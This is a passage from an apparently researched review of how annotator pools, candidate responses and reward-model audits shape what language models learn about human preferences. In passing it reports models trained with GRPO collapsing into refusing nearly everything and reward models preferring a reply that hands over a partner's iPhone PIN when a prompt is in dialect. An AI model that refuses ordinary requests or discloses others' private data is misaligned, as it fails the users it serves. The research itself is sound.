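Another of the PRISM studies ranked 21 models separately by region, using conversations from participants who had completed an equal number of each type. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US, Meta's Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B, a French model, was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this movement may be chance, because random draws of 100 people were noisy enough to make the top ten models hard to tell apart. Rankings also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite.

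Developers have since replaced all of these models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a similar comparison of 28 newer ones, with 23,404 participants in the UK and the US. Participants talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns and then chose between them. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth.

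Differences between groups therefore still appear with models newer than those in PRISM, at least in two countries. The size of the shifts in rank is harder to interpret, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny difference in preference could move a model several places. The top-ranked model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 95.6% probability of being the best overall and also came first among older people in both countries. Petrova and colleagues all work for Prolific, which sells access to this kind of participant and so has an interest in the conclusion that recruitment matters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) supports their findings with separate data, reporting substantial differences between groups of voters on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare models.

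### A hundred people rating the same conversations

PRISM participants mostly rated answers to different prompts, which makes it hard to separate differences between people from differences between conversations. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by having 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters from twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity, and later dropped 19 raters for poor work. Each rater answered 16 questions about matters such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating.

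About 60% of the ratings were "safe" and 33% were "unsafe", with the rest unsure. Google's safety experts were much stricter. They labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when most raters had called them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

*GRASP* (2023) measures how far these disagreements followed demographic lines. It divides the level of agreement within a group by the group's level of agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that the group has something of a shared view. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. Latine raters had a ratio of 1.14 and White men had a ratio of 1.26, largely because White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. However, the pool contained only nine White men and nine Asian women, which is too few to treat as typical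 of either group.

Agreement was low even within the groups that agreed most. Latine women had the highest score, 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so one Latine woman's ratings would have been a poor guide to another's.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses these ratings together with others from the US and India. Knowing which person rated which conversation accounted for about 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%. A rater's identity already captures everything stable about that person, including demographics, so the one-point increase does not measure how much demographics explain. On their own, the demographic variables and the collection phase accounted for 28%, though the phase may be responsible for much of that.

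More recent work suggests the same. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) describes language models trained to predict individual annotators' ratings from their demographics. Predictions improved mainly for annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, which suggests that the models were using the combination to identify individuals and had learned little about what, say, older women tend to think. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that the amount of disagreement among people about a text predicted whether a labelling model would agree with a given annotator far better than the annotator's gender, race or education did.

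The make-up of a pool can change how models rank even when demographics barely predict what its members think, because small average differences between groups are enough to change the winner. Suppose 55% of older people and 45% of younger people prefer model A to model B. Guessing a person's choice from their age would be right only 55% of the time, but a pool of older people would put A first and a pool of younger people would put B first. With differences this small, a developer would learn almost nothing about the groups from one or two recruits from each.

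### Whether a rating is a preference

All of this assumes that a rating records what somebody prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that often it doesn't. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave largely unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

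Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a participant had scored the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. One participant scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. After reading all 44 cases, the researchers judged that 25 reflected no real preference. In another 14, they thought people had made up their minds on the spot about a response that could reasonably be seen as good or bad. For example, a cautious answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

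These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the search picked out only mismatches. In a broader count, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%). But in about half of those pairs, the two responses were not identical, so different scores may have been fair.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, about 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

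Their most striking claim is that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. For this test they did not use repeated items. They worked in four steps:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept a label only when all three agreed.
2. For each annotator who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they calculated the variance of those ratings, which measures how spread out they are.
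3. They divided this by the average variance of equally large sets drawn at random from all of that annotator's ratings. A result near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme were as scattered as their ratings in general.
4. They split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew five people per prompt, and compared the majority verdicts from each half with those from the whole pool.

Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Using only that half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce the 18.6% figure. It also doesn't compare these results with those from a randomly chosen half, which would have changed some verdicts too, since majorities of five people are unstable on close questions.

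### What a consistency filter removes

A more basic problem is that the test can count real distinctions between prompts as inconsistency. Two annotators might each rate five prompts about self-harm. One gives 90, 95, 85, 90 and 95, for a variance of 14. The other gives 90 and 95 to two requests for methods, and 10, 15 and 20 to three questions about helping a friend, for a variance of 1,454. The filter would treat the second annotator as less consistent, although that person may have read the prompts more carefully. Elsewhere in the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues expect annotators to rate a question about self-injury as less harmful when the writer gives a safety reason for asking, and drawing this distinction makes an annotator's ratings within the theme more scattered.

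This may help to explain why the less consistent annotators were also more lenient. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt near 100 has almost no spread within that theme, while one who reserves high ratings for the worst prompts has a lot. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that unstable judgements bias the data towards permissiveness. It could equally mean that the filter removes people with permissive views.

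Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, gender, sexuality, age, education, income, politics and several other traits predicted inconsistency, and found only small effects. This suggests that such a filter would not cause large demographic imbalances, but with 97 annotators the test could easily miss an effect on a small group. A filter can also change the range of opinion in a pool without changing its demographics, and a reward model learns from those opinions.

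Ordinary quality checks can also remove more of some groups than others. Comparing the DICES pool before and after its check shows that Aroyo and colleagues removed 14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women, but none of the 22 Latine raters. The difference between men and women is unlikely to be pure chance, although the numbers are small. Reasons for removal included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. Most of those removed were probably careless, but a rater who sincerely found nothing unsafe in any of the 350 conversations would also have given them all the same label.

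A fairer test would be to give annotators some of the same items again later, since someone who was lenient both times would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this as a cheap first step, with repeats making up 5–8% of each person's work, and estimate that it would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. The test would still miss people who reliably interpret the question in different ways, such as one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting.

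### When everyone works under the same conditions

Annotators' judgements may also depend on how tired or distressed they are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that this could bias a whole pool in one direction, because people who work for the same company often have similar workloads and see the same disturbing material. Suppose annotators choose the warmer of two responses 50% of the time when they are rested and 70% of the time when they are under strain. If half the judgements come from people under strain, the warmer response wins 60% of the time, and the gap between the two responses' Bradley–Terry scores rises from 0 to about 0.41. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not reduce this gap.

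Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain concerns workers who moderate or label harmful content, with less about people who rank chatbot answers. If the effect is real, resampling within one company's workforce would not reveal it, because every sample would contain people working under the same conditions. A researcher would need records of those conditions, which preference datasets usually lack.

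### People who are in no draw

Resampling can show that a result depends on the pool of annotators, and which people in the data gain or lose when the pool changes, but not what people outside the data would have said. Kirk and colleagues could simulate a pool without women because they had recruited women. They couldn't simulate adding people who spoke no English or had never signed up to Prolific, because everyone they recruited spoke at least some English and had signed up to Prolific.

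Differences within a sample are a reasonable guide to people outside it only if those who don't join such studies differ from those who do about as much as participants differ among themselves. In that case, if leaving out any one recruited group changes the results little, adding groups that nobody recruited might change them little too. The sample can't be used to test this assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it, since everyone in PRISM had internet access, understood English and was willing to talk to chatbots for £9 an hour.

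Researchers can compare a pool that includes a group with one that doesn't only if they can identify the group's members. PRISM's standard questions cover age, gender, work, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, language and country. If a few of the 1,500 participants had lost their sense of smell, a researcher could find them only if they mentioned it in their own words.

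## Experiments on the answers annotators are shown

Even a pool of annotators that matched the population perfectly could miss a preference, because annotators can choose only among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at Meta, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If all four candidate responses are secular, a religious annotator still has to pick one and may pick the warmest. The developer then learns that this annotator likes warmth, but learns nothing about their preference for a religious reply.

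More annotators would face the same four replies, and more candidates help only slowly, because developers usually draw them independently, by running a model several times with some randomness. If each reply has a probability $q$ of being religious, the chance that a set of $n$ replies includes at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 4%, about 15% of sets of four replies include a religious one. Raising that share to 60% would take 23 replies per set, and few annotators would read 23 condolences carefully.

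### What people chose and what models wrote

To find out which values matter in everyday chatbot use, Zhang and colleagues first asked about 200 people in each of five countries (Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States) to judge some answers and write others themselves. People differed most along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

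- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give more weight to reason and individual choice, and are more open to social change.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values stress personal autonomy, diversity, protecting the environment and having a say in decisions.

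The differences are mild in ordinary answers. When a user wants ideas for redecorating a living room, the self-expression answer emphasises personal style, and the survival answer emphasises practical, durable furniture.

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, with four short answers to each. Two answers came from opposite ends of a value dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama also wrote the other three, which the researchers selected and labelled by hand. About 70% of the prompts tested one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The researchers scored a traditional choice 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1, then averaged each person's scores. They scored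 the survival and self-expression dimension the same way.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, 20 times each, and GPT-4o labelled where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. People's scores varied widely within every country, while the models' English answers were almost all on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. That combination matched only 41% of participants' scores. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, roughly 60–80% of the sets had no traditional answer, and survival-oriented answers were missing about as often. The models' answers leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

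The 41% figure comes from the main analysis, which excludes every case where a participant chose Llama's default answer. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude these choices, since the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave those values two of the four candidate answers. But many participants evidently liked an ordinary model's answer best, perhaps for reasons unrelated to values. When the default is included, scores shift towards self-expression but remain balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

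Dropping those choices also leaves little data about each person. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if they were evenly split. An American who chose the default at the average rate would have about three scored choices on each dimension. If everyone had picked at random among the other three answers, their scores would still have varied widely and clustered around "balanced". This is roughly the pattern in all five countries, so some of the spread is chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked so alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

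GPT-4o's part in the comparison is less worrying because it agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. Some doubt remains because that check used the short answers written for the survey, and the models' own answers could be much longer.

### How similar the models' answers are

Other researchers have found that models give similar answers, without using value dimensions to compare them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports tests of more than 70 models on 100 open-ended prompts. Different models often gave very similar answers and sometimes shared whole phrases. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, which reportedly formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

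Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. About 80% mentioned a river and 14% a weaver, and there was a long tail of rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

*Artificial Hivemind* counts two answers as convergent if their similarity score exceeds 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise this measure. They found that 20–32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas passed the threshold simply because both answers responded to the same prompt. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains after correcting for this effect. Nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unclear whether people's answers would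 have been more varied.

For an annotator, a single dominant answer with a long tail is not much better than two clusters. Four metaphors drawn at random from the newer collection would all mention a river about 42% of the time. Most of the rare comparisons came from five models that tended to list several metaphors instead of giving one. When a model gave only one, it was the river 85% of the time. This suggests that models can write less common answers but seldom do so when they give a single answer.

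### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues take advantage of this with *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt the model once to write several responses that "represent diverse values". Each response must make sense on its own and not announce its point of view. Because the model writes them in one go, it can avoid repeating what it has already written.

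Their examples include a user who is procrastinating and wants to chat. In four independent attempts, GPT-4o began every reply with "Of course!" and asked nearly the same question. When asked for four different replies, it suggested spending just five minutes on the task in one and pointed out in another that life isn't all about productivity. Across the survey's prompts, asking for different answers improved coverage of all four values, including the traditional and survival values that most ordinary sets of answers lacked.

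A second experiment tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues used 5,463 opening messages from PRISM for training and 608 for testing. They prepared three sets of candidate responses: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and answers from Llama 3.3 70B that differed from one another. GPT-4o then took the place of the annotators. For each of the four values, it chose the candidate that expressed that value most strongly, as if every annotator wanted traditional answers, for example.

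The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. The simplest was to put ten of the chosen answers in the prompt as examples. The other three were forms of fine-tuning, which changes the model itself: direct preference optimisation (DPO), supervised fine-tuning and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, which here rewarded the model's new answers when GPT-4o judged that they expressed the value more strongly than an answer in the dataset.

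GPT-4o also compared the adapted models' answers with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means that training had not moved the model towards the value. These are the win rates for the smaller model after DPO:

| Value | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Unlike answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
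| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

For every value, dissimilar answers from one model worked better than independent answers from 21 models. Using more models adds little if they all lean the same way. Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuning results as a rise in win rate from close to chance to around 70–90%. Two thirds of the 24 results with dissimilar answers fall in that range, and all 24 are between 55% and 96%. The lowest were for secular-rational values, possibly because the original models already leaned that way and had less room to move. Examples in the prompt were less reliable than fine-tuning. When given examples of survival-oriented answers, the smaller model had a win rate of 43% for survival values, so its answers became less survival-oriented.

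### What the labelling model can and cannot show

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4o both to choose the preferred answers and to score the results. Although this looks circular, they wanted to know whether training could pick up a consistent preference from a given set of candidates, and for that purpose GPT-4o's mistakes are part of the preference. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled themselves, GPT-4o's accuracy was 86% for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression.

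This is a good defence of the finding that ordinary candidates don't work. If a model can hardly learn from an annotator who cares only about traditional values, it will probably struggle even more with real people, who also care about accuracy, tone and length. It is a weaker defence of the finding that unlike candidates do work. GPT-4o rewarded answers that expressed the target value, whether or not they were otherwise good, so a religious user might still dislike the adapted model's replies.

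The comparison for GRPO was also uneven. Models trained on ordinary candidates sometimes collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to nearly everything. To prevent this, the researchers penalized them for moving away from the original model, in one case eight times as strongly as the model trained on unlike candidates. A stronger penalty would tend to lower the win rate whatever the candidates were. But unlike candidates did better even where the penalties were equal. For example, with the smaller model and traditional values, their win rate was 83%, compared with 51% for independent answers from the same model.

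### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used negatively correlated sampling to collect judgements from people. Their public dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of them are in languages other than English. In each comparison, an annotator chose one of four responses. Annotators saw three dissimilar responses and a default one in the first turn of a conversation, and four dissimilar responses in later turns. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and annotators explained many of their choices in their own words.

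At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore see directly which questions divide people.

The pool was still not representative. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and 69% of the annotators in India were men. Everyone needed some English, even to work in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions and written explanations were in English. Zhang and colleagues also selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education. In the American part, about 77% had completed at least a post-secondary qualification.

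The shared prompts probably leave out messages about struggling with a loss, because Llama drafted them and the researchers told it to avoid a list of sensitive subjects that included politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health. Annotators could raise grief in the prompts they wrote themselves, and their instructions encouraged them to talk about religion and family. But only the shared prompts show the same four replies to many different people, so the dataset may contain little evidence about the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues use to explain its purpose.

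Other researchers have already used the data. *MixDPO* (2026) uses the English part to test a training method for people with varied preferences. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) train a model on Community Alignment as a baseline for their own dataset. They object that Community Alignment covers few non-Western countries and mostly captures preferences about generic chatbot answers instead of the cultural values behind them. For their own dataset, they use language models to turn survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial comparisons.

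Neither project was designed to test negatively correlated sampling itself. The closest thing to an independent test comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. They measured how much the answers differed, but not whether a model trained on them would suit more people.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one because they measured it on only two value dimensions. Ordinary candidate answers have a serious fault if they fail to capture even two such broad dimensions, but success on both is little evidence that a set of answers also captures preferences that fit neither.

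The variety is also limited to what a language model can already write. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), which uses both Community Alignment and PRISM, notes that the same Llama model wrote all of Community Alignment's responses. Llama can easily produce a general reply about faith and strength. But someone whose religion has particular customs for the first week of mourning might find all four replies wrong, and choosing the least bad one would tell a developer very little.

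In the exploratory study, participants who disliked every answer could describe a better one. Collecting answers this way would be slower than prompting Llama, but it would produce some that Llama would never have written.

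## Audits of trained reward models

Developers rarely say who their annotators were or which answers those annotators saw. But anyone who can run a finished reward model can give it responses to score and look for patterns in the scores. Such an audit can show that a reward model scores some people's opinions higher than others', but not why, because the cause could be the annotators, the candidate responses or the language model the developer started from.

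### Scoring the answers to a survey question

An auditor can use a multiple-choice survey question as the prompt and have the reward model score each possible answer as if it were a response. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into a distribution over the answers:

$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

Here $r(q,\omega)$ is the score for answer $\omega$ to question $q$, and the sum runs over all the available answers. With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is therefore the reward model's prediction of how often annotators would pick each answer as the best.

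The next step is to compare this distribution with the answers that a group of people gave to the same question. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, devised a measure of this kind for language models, and Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, adapted it to reward models. For answers with a natural order, the alignment between a reward model's distribution $D_M$ and a group's distribution $D_G$, over a set of questions $Q$, is

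$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_M(q),\,D_G(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of answers, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other. Moving everyone by one answer gives a distance of 1. Dividing by $N-1$ puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a survey question is how important it is for a family to eat together, and the possible answers are "very", "somewhat" and "not important". A reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the model's distribution is 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. In the survey, 40% of students answered "very", 30% "somewhat" and 30% "not important". To match the students, 5.5% of the model's distribution has to move one step, from "very" to "somewhat", and 21% has to move two steps,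 from "very" to "not important". The distance is 0.055 + 2 × 0.21 = 0.475, and the alignment is 1 − 0.475/2, or about 0.76. Retired people answered 70%, 20% and 10%, which gives an alignment of about 0.98.

The result depends heavily on how widely the scores are spread:

| Scores for the three answers | Distribution | Alignment with retired people | Alignment with students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
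| 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 42%, 33%, 25% | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first two reward models rank the answers in the same order, and a developer could train exactly the same chatbot with either by adjusting the penalty for moving away from the original model. Yet the first appears to match retired people better, and the second students. The third scores all the answers equally and still looks like a good match for the students, because their answers are split almost evenly.

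### Seven reward models and sixty groups

In 2024, Elle ran seven openly available reward models on 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Santurkar and colleagues had sorted the respondents into 60 overlapping groups by traits such as age, income, religion and political party. Elle also used PRISM, where the answers have no natural order, and measured differences there with another formula, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

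Overall alignment with people varied mainly by reward model. Alignment with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models from the OpenAssistant project. As the example above suggests, this may be partly because reward models differ in how widely their scores are spread.

On the Pew questions, the seven models ranked the groups in a similar order. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

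The models agreed most on the ranking of income groups (average correlation 0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and less on region (0.45) and education (0.42), the two traits behind the main finding. The figure for citizenship was only 0.05, but this is misleading. With just two groups to rank, any two models have a correlation of either +1 or −1, and the average is 0.05 when five of the seven models agree. In PRISM, the correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66. PRISM suits this method less well because different groups seldom answered the same question.

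Elle argues that if the models had independent preferences, the groups would have similar average ranks. But the bottom row of the table shows how models with no preferences could all rank the groups in the same order. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found this pattern in language models. The researchers put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, many of which tended to choose whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the answers to correct for this, the models' choices were close to evenly spread, and the models seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread.

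Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test reward models, so this is only a possible explanation for Elle's ranking. The explanation would fit the low position of people with extreme political views, who probably agree with each other more than moderates do. A simple check would be to rank the 60 groups by their alignment with a model that scores every answer equally. If that ranking resembled the ranking for the seven reward models, the similarity between the reward models would be little evidence of whose opinions they favour. Elle does not report this comparison.

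Another difficulty is that annotators judge whether a reply is good, not whether they agree with it. Someone who thinks a more diverse population would be "a very good thing" for the country might still want a chatbot to stay neutral. Elle left out the option of refusing to answer, so the audit cannot detect this preference.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a group in the prompt, using a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question about the group's defining trait with the answer filled in. The effects were small, from 0.06 to 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and most models matched the target group better without the description. A developer therefore can't count on correcting a reward model by telling it whose preferences to use.

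### Why chat models seem to favour other people

Santurkar and colleagues had found nearly the opposite pattern in chat models. They tested nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 Pew questions. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. After training on human feedback, models' answers moved towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had an alignment of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. All the models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

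This is puzzling, because developers use reward models to train chat models on human feedback. One explanation is that the studies covered different systems. OpenAI has not released the reward models behind its chat models, and the seven that Elle tested came from other developers and were trained on other data. At least one of them, Starling, learned from the feedback of AI systems rather than people.

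The measure itself could also produce the difference. The reward model in the middle row of the table matches students much better than retired people. Reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot towards the highest-scoring answer, so a chatbot trained heavily on this model's scores might answer "very important" every time. Its alignment would then be 0.80 with retired people and 0.55 with students. The reward model and the chatbot would appear to match different groups even though both favour the same answer.

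Real chat models do give such one-sided answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden, though no large group of Americans would be that unanimous. An audit of a reward model therefore poorly predicts which groups a chatbot trained on it will resemble, unless the auditor also checks which answer scores highest.

### Changing the dialect and keeping the meaning

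Auditors can avoid some of these problems by changing one feature of a text that shouldn't affect its score. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) changed the dialect. They compared African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety that schools and employers usually treat as standard.

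The researchers started with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They removed examples containing computer code, which translation could break, leaving 1,843. Software translated these into African American Language using ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules. Speakers of the dialect had checked the rules in earlier research, giving the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

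All 17 reward models were worse at picking the better response after translation. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by up to seven, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, a user asked for the PIN to a partner's iPhone. The reward model preferred the refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but preferred a reply that gave a PIN when the question left out "is".

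Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the two versions of each response. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (0.8 is conventionally considered large). They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer such users in mainstream English.

However, the results were mixed for 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, unlike the material that reward models usually score. But the machine translations were not very natural, and their awkwardness may partly explain the models' scores. A useful control would make the same number of changes without following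 the rules of any dialect.

The drop in accuracy is the more worrying result, since it suggests that speakers of the dialect would get worse and sometimes less safe answers. It is less clear whether the preference for mainstream replies is a fault. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. They also assumed that the original RewardBench choices still held after translation, rather than asking speakers which response was better. The audit therefore measures a reward model's consistency across dialects, but can't show whether its scores match the speakers' own preferences.

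These 17 models are now old, but similar tests have found problems in newer ones. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2 gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes image reward models whose scores varied with the race and gender of the people shown.

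### Finding disagreement without group labels

The audits so far need to know which groups to look for. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who also proved the result about Borda counts, propose a method that does not. In *distributional preference learning*, a reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, it estimates an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ is

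$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

The spread can be estimated from anonymous choices because a divisive response has an unusual pattern of wins and losses. Suppose A beats B 63% of the time, and B beats a bad response, C, 99.8% of the time. If people mostly agree about A, it must be slightly better than B, so it should beat C almost every time. If A instead loses to C one time in six, the best explanation is that some people like A very much and others strongly dislike it. In the pasta example, the sauce with wine had this kind of record against the sauce with too much salt.

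For a whole dataset, the method gives one summary figure:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]+\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

The numerator of $r^2$ is the variance of average scores across responses, and the denominator adds the average variance within a response. The remainder, $1-r^2$, is the share of the variance that the method attributes to hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless one in the other. The value of $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the halves without recording which was which, so the method detected from the choices alone that they followed two different standards.

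The estimated spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the prompts. A second version of the method, which estimates a probability for each of several possible scores, did so for 13% when the researchers ranked responses by a very low estimate of their score instead of the average. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

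The $r^2$ figure is hard to interpret on its own. On the same helpfulness data, the first version gave 0.89 and the second gave 0.63, so only values from the same version can be meaningfully compared. A low value also does not show whether the hidden context is a minority with different values, a vague instruction or careless work. The test was easy, because half the data followed each standard. If a group with different preferences made only 1% of the choices, the estimated spread would hardly change.

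If nobody from the group is in the pool, the spread would not change, so a low spread is not evidence that a response suits everyone.

### Values from before the annotators

A reward model may lean towards some group because of its annotators, its training method or its starting language model. Elle's seven models differed in all three, so auditing them can't separate these causes. To do that, a researcher has to change one and keep the others fixed.

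*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting language model. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Any leanings from pretraining are therefore present before annotators make their first choice.

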